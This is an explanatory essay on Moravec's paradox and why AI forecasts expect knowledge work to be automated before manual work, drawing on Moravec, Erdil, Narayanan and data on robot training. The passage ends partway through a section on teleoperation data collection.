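# Moravec's paradox and why AI forecasts expect knowledge work to be automated before manual work

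## What forecasts mean by cognitive and physical automation

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines reach adult level on reasoning tests more easily than they reach a small child's level in perception and movement. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) follow the same pattern, giving one date for automating work done at a computer and a later date, or none, for automating physical work. The lag is the number of years between automating nearly all computer-based work and automating nearly all physical work.

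By late 2026, cognitive automation was far ahead of physical automation. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, as reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). AI also writes most of the new code at leading laboratories. Google reported a share of 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, EconoTimes, 2026). At Anthropic, the share of new production code was above 80% by June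 (*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, Ghosh, 2026). But Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell, 2026).

No robot on sale can do all the housework in an ordinary home. In Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University judged in October that no system could reliably do even all of the laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Selected households in San Francisco can hire humanoid robots from the start-up Tau Robotics to clean for $30 an hour, but a person at a central location operates each robot, with some help from AI (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026).

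### Tasks of two kinds, often in one job

A cognitive task is work whose inputs and outputs are information, so in principle someone could do it through a computer. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, similarly describes knowledge work as "activities that can take place inside a computer". A physical task is work that requires sensing and moving matter at a particular place.

Whether a task is cognitive or physical doesn't depend on how much thought it takes. Copying addresses from one form to another takes very little thought, but it is a cognitive task. Finding out why a pump rattles may take a lot of thought, but the task is at least partly physical if the mechanic has to put a hand on the casing. Typing a letter is cognitive even though a person uses their fingers to do it, because the product is text, which software can produce without any physical movement.

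Few jobs consist of one kind alone. A nurse on a hospital ward moves between the two all week, often within a few minutes.

| Part of the week | Cognitive tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving medicines | Checking the prescription against allergies and other drugs; recording the dose | Filling the syringe; finding a vein; helping a patient to swallow |
| Assessing patients | Reading charts and test results; judging whether a change is worrying | Feeling a swollen leg; attaching a monitor |
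| Wound care | Choosing the dressing; ordering supplies | Removing the old dressing; cleaning and covering the wound |
| Moving patients | Planning when each patient needs turning | Turning, lifting and steadying them |
| Handover and discharge | Writing notes; briefing the next shift; arranging care at home | Very little |

A hospital could use software for every task in the middle column and still need nurses for the tasks in the right-hand column. It might need fewer nurses, since each would spend less time at a keyboard. The automation of nursing therefore has no single date, and a forecast about cognitive tasks covers only part of a nurse's job.

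Cognitive and physical tasks also depend on each other. Newman gives the example of a nursing home resident with a hitch in their stride, which may be normal for that person or a sign that they are about to stumble. Telling which from a video counts as a cognitive task, but catching the resident does not.

### Work done in person and work that needs dexterity

Work done in person is not necessarily physical work. A teacher and a plumber both work in person, but for different reasons.

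A lesson consists mostly of information, in the form of explanations, questions and corrections, and schools taught lessons online during the Covid-19 pandemic. Classroom teaching requires little sensorimotor skill, meaning the ability to perceive surroundings and control a body in them. Teachers are in the room largely for reasons that a better robot hand would not change: children need supervision, many of them work better for an adult they know, and parents and the law expect a teacher to be there.

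A plumber can discuss a leak by telephone, but fixing it requires someone to reach behind the basin, feel whether a thread has caught, and turn a seized nut without cracking the pipe. Newman lists plumbing a bathroom among the jobs for which a robot would have to plan a long series of steps and replan when something unexpected happens, such as a bolt that will not move.

A forecast that sorts occupations by whether people attend in person will group teaching with plumbing and be wrong about at least one of them. AI could take over much of the content of teaching without any progress in robotics, though schools might keep the teachers anyway. Automating plumbing depends on progress in robotics.

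### The vocabulary of robotics

Companies use teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, to get work done and to record training data. According to The Robot Report, owners of NEO, a home robot that 1X offers for $20,000 with early delivery, can book a remote operator to do a chore the robot doesn't know and help it learn. 1X's product page, *NEO*, promises early owners only "basic autonomy". Cleaning a kitchen remains a physical task when the cleaner works through a screen, because the robot still has to push the cloth across the counter.

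A robot policy is the program or trained network that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. During teleoperation, a person does much of this instead. Engineers used to write policies by hand for each task. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, told a conference that the field is moving from programming to learning from experience (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*).

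Teleoperation gives a rough way to tell whether a robot is limited by its policy or its body. If a person can clean a kitchen through a robot that cannot do so alone, the robot's arms and cameras are good enough for that kitchen, and the limit is its policy. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* also attributes the problem to missing physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware. Newman gives more weight to hardware, pointing out that no robot hand comes close to the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Both may be right for different chores, since an operator who can wipe a counter with a clumsy gripper may not be able to thread a needle with it.

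Manipulation means handling objects with a gripper or hand. Navigation means moving a vehicle or robot through space without having to handle objects. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Fung commented that running fast is difficult but the task is clear, because the track is predictable and the finish line keeps its shape. By contrast, lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) similarly distinguishes walking from holding glassware without crushing it.

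The line between navigation and manipulation is not perfectly clean, because some navigation is hard for the same reason that manipulation is. Pathak showed the conference a robot skipping along a pavement and said it was interacting only with the ground. But he grouped climbing stairs with picking up a bottle, saying that a person doing either uses vision to correct the movement continuously.

Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A factory can avoid most of the need for it by having parts arrive in predictable positions, but in a home, clothes, toys, furniture, children and pets all move around. Fung would judge household robots by whether they can handle an unfamiliar object and recover from a mistake without help, and by how long they can work before a person has to step in. Robots are particularly weak at transfer to new tasks. Humanoid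 robots can mix cocktails and fold laundry but are still far from doing many different jobs on command, according to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), a report from a robotics conference in Boston.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of the lag often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Difficulty: physical skill is harder to build than cognitive skill.
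- Order: nearly all physical tasks will be automated later than nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Length: the lag between the two will be long.

The difficulty claim is that, given equal data, computing power, money and research time, engineers would still find it harder to match a person's hands than a person's reasoning. The claim would be stronger if robot policies kept failing on ordinary objects after training on as much data as language models have had, or if the hardware had limits that no amount of training could overcome. It would be weaker if robots improved as quickly as language models did for each unit of data and money. The contrast between the Riemann proof and the laundry is weak evidence for the claim because the inputs behind the two have been so unequal.

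The order claim is only about dates. It needs the words "nearly all" because looms, combine harvesters, dishwashers and welding robots took over a great deal of physical work long before any machine could write a paragraph. Each of these does a narrow job, usually in surroundings that people have arranged to suit it. The physical work that remains is in places that nobody has arranged for a machine. The situation in late 2026 supports the order claim. The claim would be false if general-purpose robots were working unaided in homes and on building sites while AI still failed at a large part of office work.

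A forecast that physical automation will lag long behind cognitive automation should define "long". Lags of two and twenty years have very different consequences, yet both fit the expert view in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that wider adoption of home robots "will take years". Newman reports a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI circles that robots will take over physical labour soon after AI takes over intellectual labour.

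In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a round knob and cooking and plating a fried egg. He thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. This is a good reason to distrust confident long estimates, but a weaker reason to expect robot housekeepers soon, because doing a chore once is much easier than doing it every day in a stranger's house. Newman warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene set up to avoid whatever the robot cannot do.

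The order claim can be true even if the difficulty claim is false. Suppose folding towels and drafting contracts were equally hard, meaning that a machine needed the same number of examples to learn either. Developers of language models could start from existing text, including, as Newman notes, a substantial fraction of all books. Robot developers have to make their own record of how hands fold towels because nobody had kept a comparable one. Lower investment in robotics could also delay the automation of manual work, even if the work were no harder to learn, and so could the cost of equipment. Another copy of a program costs only the computing power to run it, whereas each of Tau's cleaning robots costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News.

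The length of the lag depends on which explanation is correct. Investors can quickly end a shortage of data or money if they decide to. If the sk
ills themselves are hard to automate, the lag would probably last longer, though AI that had automated most research might shorten it too.

### Why the broader milestone comes later

Some of the gap between forecast dates follows logically from what the milestones cover. Let C be the date by which AI can do nearly all cognitive tasks, and P the date by which machines can do nearly all physical ones. A milestone that covers only computer-based work falls at C, while one that covers all work falls at the later of C and P, so it can never come before C.

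Uncertainty widens the gap between the forecast date for cognitive automation and the date for cognitive and physical automation together. A forecaster might consider the two equally hard and give each, independently, a one-in-three chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2035 and 2040. The median date for cognitive automation is then 2035. Of the nine equally likely combinations, both kinds have arrived by 2030 in one, the later arrives in 2035 in three, and the later arrives in 2040 in five. The median date for having both is therefore 2040, even though the forecaster doesn't expect physical automation to be harder or, on average, to come later.

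If better AI speeds up robotics, C and P will not be independent, as assumed here. They will tend to move together, and this part of the gap will shrink. Even so, a forecaster who gives a later date for "all work" than for "all computer work" does not necessarily accept the difficulty claim, or even the order claim. To find out, one needs the forecaster's date for physical tasks alone.

The wording of a milestone can add further years. A single robot in a laboratory could meet a milestone that requires only the ability to do the work. But if machines must actually do the work across the economy, factories have to build the robots, probably in the millions, and owners have to install and maintain them. Software also takes time to come into use after it is able to do the work, but nobody has to manufacture each copy.

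## Theory: why physical skill may be harder to build than reasoning

The wording of milestones explains some of the gap between forecast dates, but it doesn't affect whether physical skill is harder to build than reasoning. Moravec argued that it is, both because seeing and moving take far more computing power than reasoning and because evolution has had far longer to perfect them.

### Moravec's estimates of computing power

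Moravec came to his view while working on robot vision in the early 1970s. He was programming a PDP-10 mainframe to judge distances from camera images, but it was far too slow to do this in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that this put him at odds with his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

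In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far the PDP-10 fell short of human vision and of the whole brain. He assumed that human vision handles ten images a second and performs about a thousand simple operations on each, such as finding edges. That comes to 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Because not every operation has to cover the whole picture, Moravec lowered his estimate for human vision to the equivalent of 100,000 PDP-10s. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on the number of neurons and their switching speed, came to about a million PDP-10s.

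Moravec was still optimistic. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and faster when a mass market opened, so he thought the gap could close in about a decade. He compared AI to aviation, where designers made little progress until they had strong engines: "With enough power anything will fly." McCarthy disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

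Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reproduces. He wrote that for about a billion years, the animals that survived were often those that most quickly found the right action from unclear perceptions, and that this produced the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and argued that it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it. He added that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, a point that critics later used against him.

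Moravec (1991) illustrated the contrast with chess in *The Universal Robot*. Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players when someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. He estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

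These comparisons depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Moravec scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second.
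2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. In 1988 Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10 trillion, a tenth as much.

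If robots lag because they lack computing power, they should catch up as computers improve, and Moravec expected them to. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots would be in factories and some homes between 2000 and 2010, where they might clean bathrooms or cook meals from fresh ingredients. Robots that learn would follow by 2020, and robots that rehearse a task in simulation by 2030. Engineers would combine these machines with reasoning programs only in the 2030s, by which time he expected the programs to be superhuman. He therefore expected robots to do housework decades before AI reasoned better than people. His forecasts for computers have held up better than those for robots. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls his forecast of computing costs "remarkably accurate".

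### Minsky's and Pinker's versions

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, reached a similar conclusion after he and Seymour Papert set out in the late 1960s to build a robot that could play with children's building blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes needing hundreds of small programs. He also discovered problems that no adult would think of as problems, such as how to stop the robot from taking a block out of the tower it was building to use it higher up. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

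This explains why people underestimate how hard physical skill is, whatever makes it hard. They continued to do so. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, who said in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

The psychologist Steven Pinker turned the observation into a slogan in 1994, writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The slogan applies to all problems, which makes it a much broader claim than Moravec's comparison of two kinds of skill.

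### Erdil's reconstruction

How long ago a skill evolved cannot by itself explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, used this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) to show that Moravec's explanation was incomplete. Erdil then rebuilt the explanation from estimates of what the brain does.

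Erdil starts by estimating the brain's computing power. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. Erdil counts each firing as roughly one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By this count, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Moravec's 1998 estimate, which he reached by a quite different method, is at the bottom of this range.

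A person turns 30 after about a billion (10⁹) seconds. Multiplying this by the brain's estimated processing power gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for all the learning the brain has done by that age. AI developers already use this much computation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, dates the first training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2023 and compares the brain's processing power to that of one H100, a chip widely used for AI. If these estimates are right, a shortage of raw computing power no longer explains why the household robots in Moravec's schedule have not arrived.

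The human genome is too small for people to inherit much of their skill instead of learning it. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes two bits to record because it has four possibilities, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which is too low for an uncompressed genome, but the correction doesn't change his conclusion.) Recording the strength of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times as much. Moravec noted the same mismatch in his 1998 book, writing that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome is too small to specify those of a human brain.

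Genes can pass on the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some instincts, as well as the eyes and hands, but each child still has to learn to walk and grasp. The "billion years of experience" that Moravec described therefore cannot be a store of finished skills. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) adds that nervous systems evolved together with the bodies they control, so the two fit each other closely. Designers have to create that fit in a robot.

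The best AI systems use at least as much computing as a brain and much more data, so if they still do worse at a skill, Erdil infers that the brain has a better method for learning it. He expects this only for skills that are old, because natural selection is slow, and only if being better at them helped animals leave more offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but a gifted communicator gained little in a species where nobody else could communicate well.

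Erdil acknowledges that the argument assumes better designs existed for evolution to find. If evolution had quickly reached the best possible eye or hand, the remaining time would have brought no improvement.

Erdil's premise about data is more doubtful, because it holds for language but probably not for sight and movement. Gurevich and Blass quote a calculation by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is 50 times as much as the text then used to train a large language model. Some of what Erdil attributes to a better learning method may come from more experience.

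### The gap between average and best performers

Strong selection over a long period leaves little difference between people. Erdil points out that nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. He thinks the paradox seems strange because people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average one. They therefore rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than muscle control, but he believes the true order is the reverse.

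Erdil turns this into a forecasting rule. The wider the performance gap on a task between the median person and the best people after equal training, the sooner AI should automate it. He treats the rule as one signal among several. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, later used it as one of four scores for rating occupations.

The rule is hard to apply because different skills have no common unit. A mathematician's output might be ten times the average, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a plumber to be ten times as good. Some physical skills also vary widely. Two violinists or two surgeons may practise for the same number of years and still differ greatly in skill, yet Erdil places surgery among the jobs that will resist automation.

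The gap between people's abilities also leaves out the abilities everyone shares. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. If he was right, the difference between an average mathematician and a brilliant one is a small addition to a very large shared ability. A machine needs that shared ability too, and the gap doesn't show how hard it is to build.

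### Erdil's predictions after two years

Erdil listed four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate relatively early, in whole or in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that requires no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images, where the audience does not need the artist to be human
- much of senior management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them.

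He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their work until after AI had automated these tasks. Teachers and pharmacists are not in this group, because their jobs need little dexterity.

The predictions about mathematics and software have been largely accurate. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic. AI research is also becoming more automated, though Claude leads only about a quarter of it at Anthropic. Robots still cannot reliably do a household's laundry, and plumbing is harder. Art and management are less useful tests because Erdil allowed that people might still prefer human artists and that managers might keep their jobs.

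In December 2024, it was fairly safe to predict that AI would automate software work, because language models could already program, but bolder to predict the same for science. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that tasks requiring scientific skills were less open to automation by language models. Erdil argued the opposite, because evolution had never optimised people for scientific reasoning. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support his view.

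AI's faster progress in programming and mathematics is weaker support for Moravec's evolutionary explanation, because each field has another advantage that could account for it. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online for AI to learn from, and proof-checking software can immediately verify whether an AI system's proof is correct.

### Narayanan's test of the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested whether the paradox is true. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. He divides them into four groups:

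| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring the brightness of an image; playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers are interested in football because people show that it can be done, and in web search because it is useful. They have little reason to discuss noughts and crosses, which any programmer can solve, or predicting stock prices, on which there has been almost no progress. If they leave out the tasks that are easy for both people and machines and those that are hard for both, the remaining tasks will necessarily be ones where people and machines have opposite strengths. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

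An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes the same argument and predicts little or no correlation between the two kinds of difficulty. One commenter's possible explanation is that "easy" and "very difficult" examples of one kind of task, such as recognising objects, may differ only about tenfold in the computing they need, while different kinds of task may differ many thousands of times. How hard a task feels would then be a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

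The objection refutes Pinker's slogan. It is much weaker against Moravec's original claim, which compares the computing required for perception and movement with that required for reasoning. Adding noughts and crosses to the sample of tasks would not change how many operations a robot needs to match a retina.

A sample of all conceivable tasks is also the wrong sample for forecasting job automation. Employers seldom pay people for work that machines already do cheaply, and they cannot hire anyone to do what no human can, so most of the tasks that researchers ignore are already absent from the labour market. But the work left to people is therefore hard for machines almost by definition, which makes a long list of surviving manual jobs poor evidence for the paradox.

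### Whether reasoning can be separated from older skills

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s worked out how to stack blocks according to fixed rules. Such programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed on real problems, which require common sense. Common sense is itself supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that nobody can develop it separately.

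If so, the claim that knowledge work will be automated before manual work is doubtful, because AI could not replace lawyers or scientists without first acquiring much of what an animal knows about the world. Moravec saw some of this problem himself in 1991, when he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues instead that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition. That argument is philosophical, but there is also some experimental evidence from ARC, a family of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from coloured grids. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) split the task into two stages, describing the grids and then reasoning about them, and found that much of AI's disadvantage against people came from perception. In one set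 of 38 errors, 32 came from misreading the grids and six from faulty reasoning.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planned competently once it had an accurate description of the objects on the screen and how they behaved. More than 90% of the efficiency gain came from presenting the scene better rather than from longer reasoning, although this was a single trial. Both studies suggest that a model can reason well about things it perceives badly, so reasoning and perception are at least partly separable.

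Physical skill and reasoning are harder to separate in a robot. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot policies on tasks such as picking up an object by a particular part. The success rate roughly doubled when a grip on any part counted, so in many of the failures the robot had grasped the object in the wrong place. Better reasoning might fix those failures, and to that extent progress in cognitive AI should help robots too. It would not help with the attempts that failed even when any grip counted.

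In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". By November this was no longer true of mathematics. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, like the rules of chess, but no mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His broader suggestion that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth looks much weaker as a result.

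One of Narayanan's explanations is still plausible. He suggested that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to get immediate and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn which moves won, but nothing can score millions of legal arguments in the same way. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, is an excellent verifier, so this explanation should have led him to expect the success in mathematics. Law and medicine remain better tests of open-ended reasoning.

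A theory about feedback would also predict, without appealing to evolution, that much physical work will be automated late. It may be possible to check with a camera whether a robot has folded a shirt, but every attempt takes time and a failed one may break something. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, AI struggles in the physical world partly because sensors give noisy and partial information, robots must respond in real time, mistakes have physical consequences, and there is no way to reset.

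### Computer vision was hard until about 2012

Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until 2012 and 2013, when deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, greatly improved object recognition in pictures. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. They had to wait for graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once, and for someone to think of using them for AI. He warns that robotics could have a similarly sudden breakthrough, and that relying on the paradox to rule one out gives false comfort.

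Vision only partly fits the evolutionary argument. Sight is ancient and vital to survival, and most people are about equally good at recognising a cat, so by Erdil's reasoning it should be among the hardest skills to reproduce. It did take a long time. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline cats in photographs as well as people until the 2010s. Yet they could do this years before chatbots could write fluent English, although language is a much newer skill. Erdil can account for this because his theory also gives weight to data, but that means evolutionary age alone cannot explain the order in which computers acquired these skills.

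The same history favours Moravec's argument from computing power. Vision improved when researchers had much faster chips, as he had predicted in 1976. He had already seen signs of this improvement in the 1990s, when the computers available to AI researchers became faster after decades at about a million instructions a second. In 1998 he wrote, "Suddenly machines are reading text," and added that robots were driving themselves across the country.

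It is unclear how far this precedent applies to robots. Labelling a photograph is a cognitive task, and a wrong label breaks nothing. People had also already put huge numbers of photographs online, while robot developers have no comparable supply of data. The ARC results suggest that even perception is not fully solved. Computer vision was hard for decades and then improved greatly within a few years. That is a good reason not to assume manipulation will always be hard, but it cannot be used to predict when manipulation will improve.

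### An order without dates

The arguments from evolution, data and feedback all suggest that much abstract reasoning will be automated before plumbing and surgery. The events of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this order, but none of the arguments provides a timescale in years.

Erdil tried to derive a date for human-level AI in general. He assumed that developers must search for learning algorithms as good as the brain's, and that the search needs somewhere between the computing they have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. He treated every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If the total computing used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then said the true figure should be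 significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing. The range is too wide to give a precise date for AI, and he did not estimate a separate date for robots.

Moravec repeatedly changed his forecast of when computers would match the brain. By his own account, he thought in the mid-1970s that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years. By the end of that decade he was allowing 20 years. In 1988 he expected the necessary computing power to cost $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the power required tenfold, but prices were falling faster, and he expected a $1,000 machine to provide it by about 2030. These dates are for hardware, and his 1991 schedule shows that his predictions of when hardware would lead to working robots were much less reliable.

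The length of the lag between reasoning and physical skill depends on how fast computing grows, as well as on how much harder physical skill is. Suppose that physical skill needs a thousand times as much computing as reasoning, counting better methods as extra computing. Robots will then be 15 years behind if computing grows tenfold every five years, the rate that Moravec found in 1976, but only three years behind if it grows tenfold every year. Nobody has measured the factor of a thousand, and the growth rate depends on how much companies spend on chips, robots and data.

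## Measurements of data, computing power and hardware

Nobody knows how much more computing physical skill needs than reasoning, but researchers have measured how far robots trail language models in training data, computing power and hardware. These measurements are mainly useful for estimating how long the automation of manual work will lag behind that of knowledge work. Companies can pay people to record physical work if robots lack training data, but better software won't be enough if robots lack durable hands with a sense of touch.

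### The advantages of working only with information

Developers of language models could copy a huge stock of existing text at almost no cost. Training a robot policy requires recordings of what the robot's cameras saw and how its motors moved, and each hour of recording takes at least an hour of someone's work.

Programs are also cheap to run in parallel, but a company that wants a thousand robots to practise at once has to buy, house and repair them all. A thought experiment in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, puts the cost of running 1,000 robots for a year on varied work at about a billion dollars, or a million dollars per robot.

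After a failed attempt, a program can return to its exact starting state, but a robot that fails to fold a shirt needs someone to crumple the shirt again. Some materials can be used only once. The start-up Physical Intelligence had to buy extra oranges to teach a robot to peel them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

Computers can check code and proofs, but someone has to look under the sink to see whether a robot has fixed a leak, possibly more than once, because a badly seated washer may hold for a week before it leaks.

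Unlike programs, robots wear out. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, found that a few of its robots had started to fall over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, so the robot worked perfectly once it stood up again.

Finally, a robot often has less time to compute a response than a chatbot does. People who ask a chatbot to draft a contract can wait a minute for the reply, but a glass that slips out of a robot's gripper falls five centimetres in the first tenth of a second. The robot has to detect the slip and tighten its grip well before then, even if more computation would improve its response.

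### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expressed the shortage of recordings in years. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.

The estimate depends on converting data into time. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens a word and an adult who reads 300 words a minute. At those rates, a training set of 20 trillion tokens leads to Goldberg's result:

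1. Twenty trillion tokens make about 15 trillion words.
2. Reading them at 300 words a minute takes 51 billion minutes, or about 98,000 years without a break.
3. The largest dataset from remotely operated robots that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, and many robots working together had produced it in less than a year.
4. At roughly one year of recordings per year, robot developers would need about 100,000 years to match the language data.

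A smaller training set gives a smaller gap. Sawtell-Rickson's own example comes to 100 million hours of reading, or about 11,000 years without a break (20,000 in the post).

The last step assumes that nobody collects data faster than in 2025. Goldberg does not mean it as a forecast, since he hopes to live to see general-purpose robots, and within months companies were already collecting data faster. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. GEN-0 is a robot foundation model, a policy trained first on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Generalist AI had half a million hours for its successor, GEN-1. In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* presented a model trained on over 100,000 hours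 of manipulation data that was not tied to one robot's body.

Some working robots have also produced a lot of data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years, all from machines that sort parcels.

| Dataset | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's first foundation model, from It Can Think | 10,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia's open robot model, from Sawtell-Rickson | 40,000 | 5 |
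| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| Ambi's parcel sorters, from Goldberg | 193,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0, from Generalist AI | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1, from Generalist AI | 500,000 | 57 |

Even 57 years is about 1/1,750 of Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist adds about 60 years of recordings annually and would need about 1,700 years to reach that figure. It would need 11 years if its pace doubled every year, and just over four if its pace grew tenfold every year. In November 2025 the company said that collection was accelerating, but Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, dates GEN-1 to April 2026, which implies that Generalist had still been adding roughly 10,000 hours a week.

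Hours are a crude measure of data. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. Data from twenty-two years of parcel sorting, for example, would include no examples of other tasks, such as cooking.

### Why remote operators cannot work faster

Faster computers don't speed up the collection of data by teleoperation, because the objects have to move and the operator has to react to them in real time. Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out.

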